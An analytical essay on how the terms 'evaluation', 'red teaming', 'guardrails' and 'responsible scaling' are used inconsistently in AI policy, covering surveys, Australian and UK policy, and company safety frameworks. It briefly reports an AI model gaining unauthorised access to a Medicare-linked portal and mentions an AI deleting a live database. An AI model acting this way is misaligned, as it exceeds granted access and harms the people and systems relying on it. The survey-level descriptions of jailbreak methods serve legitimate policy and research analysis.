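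Some companies do describe their methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that promised to use fine-tuning and tools in its in-depth tests to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". But the company promised these tests only if preliminary ones couldn't rule out a hazardous ability. In the invented case, someone would still have to decide whether 20% without tools rules out the ability. The assessment gave the real company 25% for having outsiders vet its test methods, partly because the company sought their input only "as deemed appropriate".

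Early evaluators were open about this difficulty. In the Asterisk interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes was asked how evaluators would decide that a model was too dangerous to release, and said they were still thinking about how that would work. In the 2023 talk, Barnes called the group's evals subjective, which is awkward for anything meant to become a standard. The proposed remedy was to write down exactly what the human testers do, although Barnes expected that auditors would always need some "wiggle room".

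### "Evaluation", "testing" and "assessment" in three professions

Part of the confusion arises because people learned the same words in different jobs. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, compared AI researchers, software engineers and people who work on governance. AI researchers mostly evaluate models. For them, "testing" means checking a trained model on data it hasn't seen, and "validation" means checking it earlier on a different set. Software engineers care about the quality of the whole system, of which the model is one part. People in governance want to assess the system's risks and effects for the public. In Xia and Zhu's example of a self-parking car, the object-recognition model may do well on every image, but the car also has to manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

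Suppose a regulator asks whether a company has assessed its system for screening job applicants. A researcher could answer yes because the model is accurate on unseen data, and an engineer could answer yes because the software works as specified. Both could give that answer even if nobody has looked at which applicants the system rejects.

Xia and Zhu proposed a shared vocabulary. They reserve "testing" for running a model or system and comparing what it does with what it should do. "Risk assessment" covers the likelihood and consequences of harm, and "impact assessment" covers wider, longer-term effects on people and society. "Validation" means checking that the system meets its users' needs, rather than scoring it on a validation dataset.

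This would help with the ambiguous words, but less with "evaluation", which Xia and Zhu use as the general term for everything from benchmarks to impact assessments, including checks that don't involve running the system. AISI's definition covers only capabilities. Red teaming also fits the scheme awkwardly, because Xia and Zhu count it as testing and say that each test case should specify the expected outcome, but red teamers are often looking for things that nobody expected.

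### Red teaming before and after the executive order

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency took up the idea for computer security in the 1980s, and security firms made it a profession.

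AISI and Google DeepMind relate red teaming to evals in different ways. AISI treats red teaming as one kind of evaluation, in which experts both test a model's capabilities and try to break its safeguards. At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues use capability evaluations to decide whether a model needs protections, and red teaming to decide whether those protections are good enough. A Google DeepMind red team might therefore test a model whose capabilities are already known, while an AISI red team might still be finding out what they are.

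President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, dedicated teams usually do this testing using adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. The flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, or risks of misuse.

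*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared this definition with six red-teaming exercises. In five of them, companies tested their own models: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's language model Gopher, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Feffer and colleagues could see only what the organisers had disclosed, so the companies may have done more.

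The exercises had little in common. Some used hand-picked experts, some used crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some used language models to attack other language models. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but two exercises lasted six or seven months. Some had a specific target, such as risks to national security, and others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. People with little time tended to fall back on easy attacks, which left the harder ones untested. In one case, part of what the testers called red teaming was open-ended exploration of what the model could do.

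Reporting varied just as much. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and one of those three released a full set of 38,961 attacks. All six exposed problems, including some that more systematic methods had apparently missed, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the important problems, but they gave so few details of their fixes that Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell.

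Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers on red teaming and "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). In 20 of these, people wrote or judged the attacks by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 used an algorithm to keep altering a prompt until something went wrong, and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as poor safety training in less common languages. Most of the papers (69) dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data.

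The executive order's definition is too broad, since all of this fits it. It is underspecified more than ambiguous, because it doesn't settle which risks to look for, who should take part, what resources they should have, or what to do with the findings. Feffer and colleagues thought that "red-teaming" was useful as a "big-tent idea", but they also thought that offering it as the answer to every worry "verges on security theater". When the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments, even companies experienced in red teaming wanted clearer guidance.

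### Whether definitions have converged since

Definitions of red teaming have converged more than the practice has. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition of AI red teaming, published after the order's revocation, is worded much like the order's. They also found that the field still lacked consensus on scope, structure and criteria. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes AI red teaming as lacking "a coherent theoretical foundation", though it finds a common aim of covering as many of a system's possible harms as possible. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, people at outsourcing firms described red teaming as simulating attackers to find technical risks, while a risk manager described it as closer to content moderation done in advance.

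Proposals for fixing the term differ. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity red teaming, partly so that testers also attack the parts of a system that aren't AI. Majumdar and colleagues also want to learn from cybersecurity, but they complain that security teams had already reduced red teaming to an adversarial exercise. They want it to start before anyone builds the system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI. Under their proposal, a red team could do useful work with no model to attack, which the executive order's definition doesn't clearly allow.

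More recent surveys still find wide variation in how models are tested. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) sorts exercises by number of participants, from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000, by expertise, and by whether people worked alone or in teams. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies from 2018 to 2026 on evaluation and safety, and report that organisations differ in their test protocols, the attackers they have in mind, the number of attempts they allow, and who or what judges the answers. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two public tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, have standardised parts of the work. But across the ten leading models they examined, Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety protocol that developers had applied consistently.

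Testing by outsiders also varies, because companies give testers different access and report that access inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes describing access in terms of what testers can do with the model, what they know about it, and how much time they have.

Governments have made more progress on automated tests. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* described the aim as a "consistent approach" around the world. Shared software makes it easier for two laboratories to run the same test, though they still have to choose the same settings. A network of government institutes from ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, has also been working on common methods. It used to be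 called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but AISI now gives it a name that drops "safety" and adds "evaluation", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

After the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations. The network finished its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. AISI (2026) reported that at a meeting in Seoul that month, members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate AI agents, where the choice of tools matters most.

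### Does a young science need a broad word?

This looseness can reasonably be defended, because testing advanced AI is new and nobody knows yet which methods will prove good. AISI said after its first year that it uses suites of tests because "there is no one test which is the test". If the field had defined "eval" in early 2023 as a set of questions with a score, it would soon have needed another word for tests of agents. Shevlane and colleagues also hoped that evaluations would eventually examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and a narrow definition might have excluded that.

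The surveys don't really contradict this. Ulurmak and Kurban complain about attempts, judges and reporting, and a narrower meaning for "eval" wouldn't fix any of those problems. They want researchers to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and to record which version of a model they tested, but they don't ask everyone to run the same test. Researchers can follow this advice while calling almost anything an eval.

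The science is young, which is a good excuse for using a broad word but a poor one for leaving out the set-up, because evaluators have known since at least 2023 that tools and fine-tuning can change a result. There are better reasons to keep some details secret. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the results, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that publishing clever elicitation techniques could help people misuse a model. These are reasons to withhold the questions and the best prompts, but a company can do that and still disclose that its model had tools and three tries at each task.

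## Guardrails: filters, company rules and laws under one word

The invented company in the first section said it had "guardrails in place" as well as evaluations. Nobody in AI coined "guardrail", so there is no original definition to check later uses against. Merriam-Webster's *Guardrail* dates the word to 1860, and Dictionary.com's *guardrails* still defines it only as "a protective railing, as along a road or stairway". The Dictionary.com entry also quotes a BBC report of 5 December 2026 about "guardrails on AI development".

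### From roads to politics to software

American commentators used the word figuratively long before it reached AI. On 18 March 1993 the Wall Street Journal ran an editorial by Daniel Henninger called "No Guardrails". Henninger complained of people who "have no notion of self-control", so by guardrails he meant manners and habits. Anderson's *Guardrails* says the paper's opinion writers have often used the phrase since. The blog post *Broken guardrails, faulty welding* (2016) notes that David Frum opened a 2016 Atlantic article, "The Seven Broken Guardrails of Democracy", with Henninger's editorial. By late 2020 the newsletter *everybodys saying it guardrails* was treating the word as a verbal fad. One of its examples came from Richard Stengel, a former head of Time magazine, who thought the First Amendment too broad and wrote that "we must add new guardrails", meaning limits on speech, probably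 legal ones.

In August 2022, the makers of Visual Studio Live Share, a tool for editing code together, offered "guardrails" that let a company keep outsiders out of its sessions. That October, the journalist Kevin Roose wrote that some people worried about the release of open-source generative AI models "without guardrails". *Definition of "guardrail"* quotes both uses and gives the figurative meaning as any barrier designed to prevent accidents or mistakes.

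The chipmaker Nvidia used the word "guardrails" in a product name. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a free toolkit for adding "programmable guardrails" to chatbots. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) traces the idea of guardrails to earlier research that may not have used the term.

The Nvidia paper came out in October 2023. On the 27th of that month, just before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warned that "without appropriate guardrails, such technologies can pose significant risks". The government had asked leading companies for their policies in nine areas, including security controls and labels for AI-generated material. The government didn't explain whether "guardrails" meant only those policies or also laws. The word was already common in newspapers by then, and nothing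 suggests that the officials took it from Nvidia.

### Five meanings, and what would make each claim false

Engineers mostly use "guardrail" for a filter or a set of rules around a model. Nvidia's toolkit, for example, works "like a proxy" between the user and the model. The developer writes sample messages and rules for what should follow them. When a user types something, a language model turns it into a short standard description, and the software looks for a matching rule. A developer might write a rule that the chatbot declines political questions. If no rule matches, the model generates the next step. Developers can also have a language model check whether the user is trying to get around the restrictions and whether the draft reply is legal, ethical and harmless.

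In this sense, "this system has guardrails" is false only if nothing constrains what goes into the model or comes out of it. Rebedea and colleagues count rules that keep a chatbot to a particular style of language, so a travel chatbot whose only rule is to sound cheerful has guardrails. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) includes even weaker constraints. It says developers usually set guardrails through system prompts, which are standing instructions that might tell the model to be caring, respectful and honest. The model might not follow them. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about a tool that has a language model sort messages into categories, which "lacks guaranteed reliability" because it depends on the model understanding the categories.

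A model may also refuse a request because of its training. Rebedea and colleagues call these refusals "rails embedded at training" and note that users can't easily change them. In this sense, the claim that a model has guardrails is false if the model would answer anything without its filters and standing instructions.

Rebedea and colleagues' test of gpt-3.5-turbo shows the two kinds of protection working together. Without Nvidia's checks, the model turned away 93% of harmful prompts. With checks on both its input and its output, the figure rose to nearly 99%, but the checks also blocked 2% of helpful requests. The harmful prompts were those rated most harmful in a collection from Anthropic, and subtler requests might be harder to catch. The checks also relied on a "well-aligned" language model to do the judging, so they depended partly on that model's training. Rebedea and colleagues advised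 developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

Other guardrails are rules for the people in an organisation. *The 10 guardrails*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, starts with an accountability process, which includes naming an overall owner for the organisation's use of AI, writing a strategy and training staff. The ninth guardrail is to keep records that outsiders can check. A company could follow all ten without installing a filter if its risk assessment called for other controls. A company's claim to have guardrails of this kind is false if it never adopted the rules or if it ignores them, and a customer can't find that out by using its chatbot.

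Others use "guardrail" to mean a law. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, argue that the technology can't provide hard guarantees, so society should put guardrails around its use, through "government legislation and company self-monitoring". Their own system for valuing shares gives different answers when run twice on the same information, and about two-thirds of its valuations fall within 7% of the average. They suggest that financial applications might have to disclose such variation and that AI companions might have to verify users' ages, neither of which would change the model itself.

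The claim that a product has legal guardrails is almost always literally true, because consumer and discrimination law already covers most products. But speakers usually mean a law written for AI, and in that sense the claim is false wherever no such law covers the use in question. It is also false when the only thing in force is a promise. The press called the September 2026 White House accord guardrails, for example, but Londoño's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes it as a voluntary document.

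Guardrails can also restrain the government. A week after that piece, Londoño (2026) wrote *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It argues that the state's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which endangers constitutionally protected expression, "making guardrails on government equally as urgent". This meaning is close to Frum's, and Merriam-Webster quotes an April 2026 article that uses the word this way, for "oversight guardrails" on an American spy program. Strictly, a chatbot can't have guardrails of this kind. Saying that it does would most nearly mean that the law protects its maker from arbitrary punishment, which is false if officials can sanction the company at will.

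Someone who calls for "more guardrails on AI" in the legal sense usually wants the government to have more power over AI companies. Londoño wants firmer limits on that power, but both could agree with a speech in favour of strong guardrails.

### How a filter comes to sound like a law or a character trait

In June 2026 Jared Perlo of NBC News wrote that Anthropic had released its model Fable 5 "with a strict set of guardrails" that stopped it from answering a range of questions about cybersecurity or biology. Merriam-Webster quotes the sentence as an example of usage. A reader can't tell from it whether Anthropic had trained the model to refuse or put a filter in front of it. If a filter blocks the answers, the model itself may still give them to anyone who can run it without the filter, though many readers would probably picture a cautious model. Trained refusals stay with a model when someone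 copies it, although further training can weaken them.

The comparison with roads also makes a filter sound official. A public authority usually decides where a highway barrier goes, and the carmaker has no say. With an AI filter, the company that sells the system typically decides what to block and can change that decision overnight, which it couldn't do with a law. A complaint against the image company Midjourney alleged that it had recently "eliminated guardrails" that stopped users from making videos that infringed the plaintiff's rights, according to a September 2025 news report that Merriam-Webster also quotes.

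Suppose a city housing office buys a chatbot to answer tenants' questions, and the seller says it has guardrails. The seller means a filter for threats and obscenity, but the official who signs the contract thinks the chatbot won't give a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. A simple filter wouldn't catch that error, because a wrong deadline contains no banned words. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski warn about this kind of gap in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, writing that a company that relies on filters alone "may just be managing appearances". They advise buyers who are told that a system has guardrails to ask which risks the guardrails miss, how consistently they work, what evidence supports them and what happens when they fail.

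Burt and colleagues all work for Luminos.AI, a vendor with an interest in persuading companies that filters aren't enough. They also describe filters as cruder than some are. Nvidia's toolkit could compare a reply with a source document, which might catch the wrong deadline. In tests on equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, this check was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another check runs the same question through the model several times and looks for disagreement among the answers. On 20 trick questions with no right answer, gpt-3.5-turbo declined or flagged a possible error on 65%, and adding the check raised that to 95%. These results come from 2023 models and small tests, but even then "guardrails" could mean more than a list of forbidden words, so the housing official would still want to know which kind the seller had installed.

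### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia gave the word "guardrail" an unusually exact meaning by publishing a numbered list. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, published on 5 September 2024, set out ten guardrails for organisations throughout the AI supply chain. A company that says it follows guardrail 7, for instance, is saying that people affected by its AI systems can challenge how those systems are used or the results they produce. Ed Husic, the responsible minister, said that people wanted "protections in place if things go off the rails", according to Analytics Insight's *Beyond the Hype*.

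The legal standing of the ten guardrails was less clear. The department stated that the standard created no new legal duties, but much of the text reads like law. Organisations "must maintain records", for example, and "must" provide ways to contest decisions. The department also told businesses that by complying with the standard they would "also comply with international laws", because its language matched international standards. But the documents it named were a management standard and a US risk framework, and matching their language doesn't satisfy any particular country's law.

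The same month, the department's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) sought public comment on making guardrails compulsory. An earlier consultation had found broad agreement that voluntary ones were not enough. The government offered three legal options: amending existing laws field by field, passing a framework law along with changes to existing ones, or passing a new AI Act for the whole economy. Low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather, would be exempt from the new duties. The paper's list of key definitions includes "deployer", "end user" and "AI supply chain" but not "guardrail", though the ten guardrails it proposes make the meaning fairly clear.

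The first nine proposals closely matched the voluntary ones, but the tenth did not. The department explained that the voluntary version asked organisations to consult the people their AI affects, while the mandatory version called for conformity assessments, which check whether a system meets the requirements. So "we comply with guardrail 10" could have meant that a company had met with its customers or that its system had been formally checked.

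The compulsory version never became law. In October 2025 the department issued simpler guidance built on six "essential practices". On 2 December the government released its National AI Plan, which relies on existing law, with help from a new AI Safety Institute. The same day, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the government's decision against mandatory guardrails "a major reversal". IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* also described this approach as a replacement for the mandatory guardrails the government had been exploring. The plan's chapter on safety, published as the department's *Keep Australians safe*, doesn't use the word "guardrail".

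Critics went on using the word. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, reported that the AI researcher Toby Walsh had warned about the country's "lack of guardrails". The ten voluntary guardrails were still on a government website, so Walsh presumably meant enforceable rules.

In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced new "mandatory" safeguards and a regulator to enforce them (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026). Planned legislation would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls at every stage and report incidents rapidly, with significant penalties for failing to comply (Xinhua, *Australia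 to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). Companies would also have to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

The "mandatory guardrails" proposed in 2024 and the "mandatory safeguards" planned in 2026 are different policies, though a reader could easily mistake one for the other. The 2024 proposal covered anyone who developed or deployed AI in a high-risk setting, and one of the harms it described was résumé-screening software that discriminates by ethnicity or gender. The 2026 plan is for what the Associated Press calls "all frontier AI companies" operating in Australia. The duties announced in November would do little about a recruitment firm that bought a biased screening tool from a small supplier, but would do more about a powerful model that breaks into a government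 website.

### Should people stop using the word?

*Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?*, published by the digital agency dxw, gives both sides of an argument among its staff about whether to drop the word. Those who wanted to drop it argued that it gives clients a false sense of security. A barrier on a cliff road is fairly predictable, and when it fails people can usually see where. An AI guardrail may be just an instruction in capital letters, or a second AI that checks the first, and nobody knows quite how likely it is to fail until something goes wrong, such as an AI deleting a company's live database. Those who wanted to keep the word argued that road barriers fail too, sometimes from corrosion that drivers cannot notice. They also thought people already understood the metaphor well enough and it was too late to change it.

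The blog post *guardrails what guardrails* (2026) quotes an essay that makes a different complaint about the word, as used in American politics. According to the essay, "guardrail" suggests that some wise person inspected the road long ago and made it safe, which risks "reducing the rest of us to spectators". If that is right, the word might also make the public less likely to ask who checked an AI system.

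The review *AI is Like…* describes five points at which metaphors can influence policy: what people invent, how scholars study a technology's effects, which problems reach officials, how officials see their options, and how legislators and judges treat the technology. Its 55 analogies are comparisons for AI itself, and "guardrail" is not among them. Much of the evidence for metaphors' influence is historical. For example, some scholars think that describing electric cars as "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers interested during a slump in the industry. Such cases are suggestive, but it is hard to know what the engineers would have done without the phrase.

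The review also cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures like those in public health. The effect was modest, as a majority favoured law enforcement under either metaphor, though a smaller one under "virus". The participants were also giving opinions about crime, not writing laws about AI. Vivid language has had mixed results in real campaigns too. A focus on gruesome injuries seems to have helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but it worked less well against "killer robots".

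This is weak evidence that "guardrail" misleads anyone about AI, and dxw's staff were drawing on experience with clients, not a study of what clients understood. The stronger reason for caution is the ambiguity, which doesn't depend on any psychological effect. A new word wouldn't necessarily remove it, since "safeguards" already means filters and refusals to the people who test models, and legal duties in the Australian announcement. Naming the measure would be more useful. "We filter replies for threats and obscenity" is barely longer than "we have guardrails", and the housing official would have known from it that nobody was checking the eviction deadlines.

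## Responsible scaling: from a proposal to government policy

Unlike "guardrail", "responsible scaling" was defined by the organization that coined it. On 26 September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, explained that a responsible scaling policy (RSP) specifies how capable a model its developer is "prepared to handle safely" with the protections already in place, and when it would be too dangerous to go on deploying AI systems or making them more capable. In AI, "scaling" often means training bigger models with more computing power, but in a footnote ARC Evals also counted better prompting, fine-tuning, plugins and tools.

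ARC Evals thought a good RSP needed five components. Limits are the specific observations that would show it was unsafe to keep scaling. Protections are what the company needs in place to contain catastrophic risks. Evaluation covers the procedures for catching warning signs early. The response is what the company will do if a model passes a limit and the protections can't quickly catch up, including whether it is prepared to pause. Accountability covers how outsiders can check that the company keeps its promises, and how the company may change them.

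One of ARC Evals' examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would need to make sure that no user, including its own staff, could get the model to help with this, and that nobody could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it couldn't prevent misuse, it couldn't let anyone use the model, even its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and stop developing models with that ability until its security improved. For more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

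As an exception, ARC Evals thought a company could sometimes keep scaling if it believed that its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else to prevent it, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that continuing to scale was no longer safe. It could therefore comply fully with its RSP while doing something it had itself called unsafe.

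ARC Evals warned that "different parties might mean different things by 'responsible scaling,'" and offered only its own view of what was important about the idea. It listed "lack of fidelity in communication" about what a policy must do to prevent the risks as a possible downside of RSPs.

### Who used the phrase first

A California state senator and Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, had probably used the phrase before ARC Evals published this definition on 26 September. ARC Evals cites the senator's press release and Donelan's speech in its first footnote without dating them, but both came earlier if the footnote was on the original page. ARC Evals could have added the footnote when it revised the page a month later, though the only paragraph it marked as changed was about regulation and pauses.

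This doesn't mean the politicians came up with the phrase themselves, because ARC Evals had already been consulting others about such policies.

Donelan asked the leading AI companies for their safety policies in September, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request seems to have changed slightly after that. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) mentions a letter about seven areas of safety, but the UK government later listed nine. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* has nine headings and reproduces answers from a letter of 5 October. The first heading is "Responsible Capability Scaling", so the government had probably added the word "capability" at least three weeks before it published its paper.

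| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Probably before 26 September | The California senator and Donelan discuss responsible scaling |
| September | Donelan asks AI companies for their safety policies |
| 19 September | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
| 26 September | ARC Evals publishes its definition |
| 5 October | Anthropic replies to the government |
| 26 October | ARC Evals revises its page |
| 27 October | The government publishes its paper and the companies' answers |
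| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit |
| December | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |

### The government's version

In its paper of 27 October, the UK government described responsible capability scaling as an emerging framework for managing the risks of frontier AI and guiding decisions about it. That description is vague, but the government also listed seven practices. Companies would assess risks before developing or releasing a model, set "risk thresholds" in advance, commit to specific protections at each threshold, and adapt the protections to each stage of development and release. They would also prepare to pause, share details with governments and other AI companies, and set up internal accountability with outside checks.

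The government's version includes all five of ARC Evals' components, but it is broader. ARC Evals was concerned with catastrophes, while the government's examples of unacceptable risk included fraud. The government also wanted the framework to cover current systems as well as future ones. Its thresholds were levels of risk, though it wanted companies to link them to dangerous capabilities, and it told companies to consider a model's potential benefits. A company that set a threshold for fraud but had no plan for biological weapons would be following part of the government's advice without having much of an RSP in ARC Evals' sense.

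The two also differ slightly on pausing. ARC Evals asked whether a company was prepared to pause further capability improvements until its protections were good enough. The government advised companies to "prepare to pause training runs or reduce access to deployed models" if they reached a threshold without the promised protections. It suggested making contingency plans and warning customers that they might lose access. These preparations would make a pause easier, but a company could make all of them without promising to pause.

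The government was stricter than most users of the phrase in wanting thresholds to include specific, testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. This is a good remedy for vagueness because it leaves few borderline cases. But the government conceded that the science of evaluation was too new for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably, and that companies might also need expert forecasts and other evidence, which observers are less likely to agree about.

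The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a few leading companies and said it should not be read as policy that must be enacted. Still, the paper gave the phrase an official definition and put it at the top of a list. In the accompanying press release, the UK government said that "several" companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action, and explained that companies would say in advance at what level of dangerous capabilities they would slow down or pause. Only Anthropic had published a policy that did this.

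### What the companies answered

The companies' answers show how much the heading could cover. The request was fairly specific, judging by the wording that Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) appears to quote. Companies were asked for any draft or final policy on managing the development and release of increasingly capable models, including "the conditions under which you'd consider it unsafe to continue AI deployment" or, where appropriate, development.

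Anthropic came closest to answering. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it welcomed the government's support for the idea and pointed to its RSP, highlighting a commitment to pause scaling, delay releases or both whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for that level of model. (Anthropic later revised the policy.) The conditions were public, though not necessarily precise. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compared Anthropic's policy with the government's guidance. One of its main recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies define verifiable risk thresholds.

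OpenAI (2023) described an unfinished policy that would cover cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, with a "spectrum of actions to protect against catastrophic outcomes". It also said that its Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft, had "some of the features" that people discussed in connection with responsible scaling policies. The board had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold, but OpenAI noted that it didn't deal with earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model.

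Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy and to the same board, whose procedures dated from 2021. It said the two companies had together defined capability thresholds, and that the board would review any model that reached one before its release. Microsoft didn't say under this heading what the thresholds were, and reaching one would only trigger the review, which wouldn't by itself stop anything. Microsoft also supported government licensing for highly capable models, which would have gone further than anything in the UK paper.

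Much of Google DeepMind's long answer described existing arrangements, such as its parent company's AI Principles of 2018, its ethics reviews and its internal councils. It then outlined a scheme it was still exploring. Before training, staff would put a model into a risk category based on its expected performance. During training, they would check that it wasn't doing much better than predicted, and afterwards they would apply the protections for its category. An expert committee would have to approve any relaxation of those protections. This is sensible, since the protections would apply until someone made the case for removing them. But Google DeepMind called them "recommended" and named no result that would lead it to stop.

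Amazon reported that its Titan models posed no added safety risks compared with access to the internet alone. For future models, it said researchers first needed a shared framework for defining and measuring a "capability". Amazon had a point, since the government hadn't defined the word by itself, but Amazon didn't say what would make it unsafe to continue.

Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described its decade of research, its Llama models, and the voluntary commitments it had made at the White House in July. Meta said these commitments reflected things it had been building into its products "for years". It gave no thresholds under the heading and didn't mention pausing.

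Observers disagreed about whether a reply like Meta's counted as an RSP. *On the UK Summit* reported that people sometimes called the companies' safety policies RSPs, and that the biggest AI companies had all produced one, "even Meta". *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, written after Meta had released Llama 3, concluded that Meta had "nothing like an RSP". The first used the term loosely for a reply to the government on any of the nine areas, while the second looked for safety commitments that depended on the results of risk assessments, which is closer to what ARC Evals meant.

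The phrase probably made it easier for companies to give general answers, because any company can describe how responsible it is. But it doesn't fully explain those answers. The government had asked directly for the conditions under which continuing would be unsafe, and most of the companies didn't give any.

### How reviewers rated the answers

Two groups rated the answers within days. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, was published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and compared the answers with the 42 practices in the government's paper. A team of 15 gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked each score. The second assessment, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023),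 came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In it, Nate Soares asked whether the policies were any good. He skimmed them, while Matthew Gray read them more closely and contributed a separate ranking.

| Company | Leverhulme score, all nine areas | Soares's rank | Gray's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
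| Anthropic | 82% | 1 | 1 (about equal) |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2 | 1 (about equal) |
| Amazon | 58% | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | 6 | 6 |

Neither group rated Inflection, a seventh company that the government added late.

The reviewers ranked the companies similarly but graded them very differently, because they were answering different questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave Anthropic a B, their grade for scores between 80% and 90%. Soares would have given every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others", and thought all the policies implied huge and unnecessary risks. A company could meet all 42 practices and still fail Soares's test, since Soares thought any technical progress towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable level of risk.

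The percentages cover everything from bug reports to labels on AI-generated images, though they are easy to misread as scores for responsible scaling. If the reviewers weighted the seven scaling practices like the rest, they made up a sixth of the marks, and a company could fail all seven and still score 83%. This helps explain how Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy, finished a point ahead of OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lost most of their points under the scaling heading, and that only Anthropic had published a policy of this kind.

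Some of the practices were too vague to distinguish the companies. All six met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the government should tighten the wording. Gray also found little to evaluate in the companies' answers, unless a company disputed the request or wrote something plainly foolish. One company might offer at most $15,000 for reported bugs and another $20,000, and it was hard to say whether the difference mattered. Gray thought a serious assessment would have to look at what the companies had done and said elsewhere. Soares proposed that independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company was imposing, so that nobody had to take the companies' word for it.

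### The argument over the name

The people most worried about AI were already arguing about the phrase before the government published its paper. Oliver Habryka, James Payor and Siméon Campos objected that the name assumes scaling can be responsible. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* spells out two assumptions: that responsible scaling is clearly possible, since otherwise the policy would have nothing to govern, and that an AI developer should keep scaling by default. Critics proposed other names, such as "conditional pause commitments".

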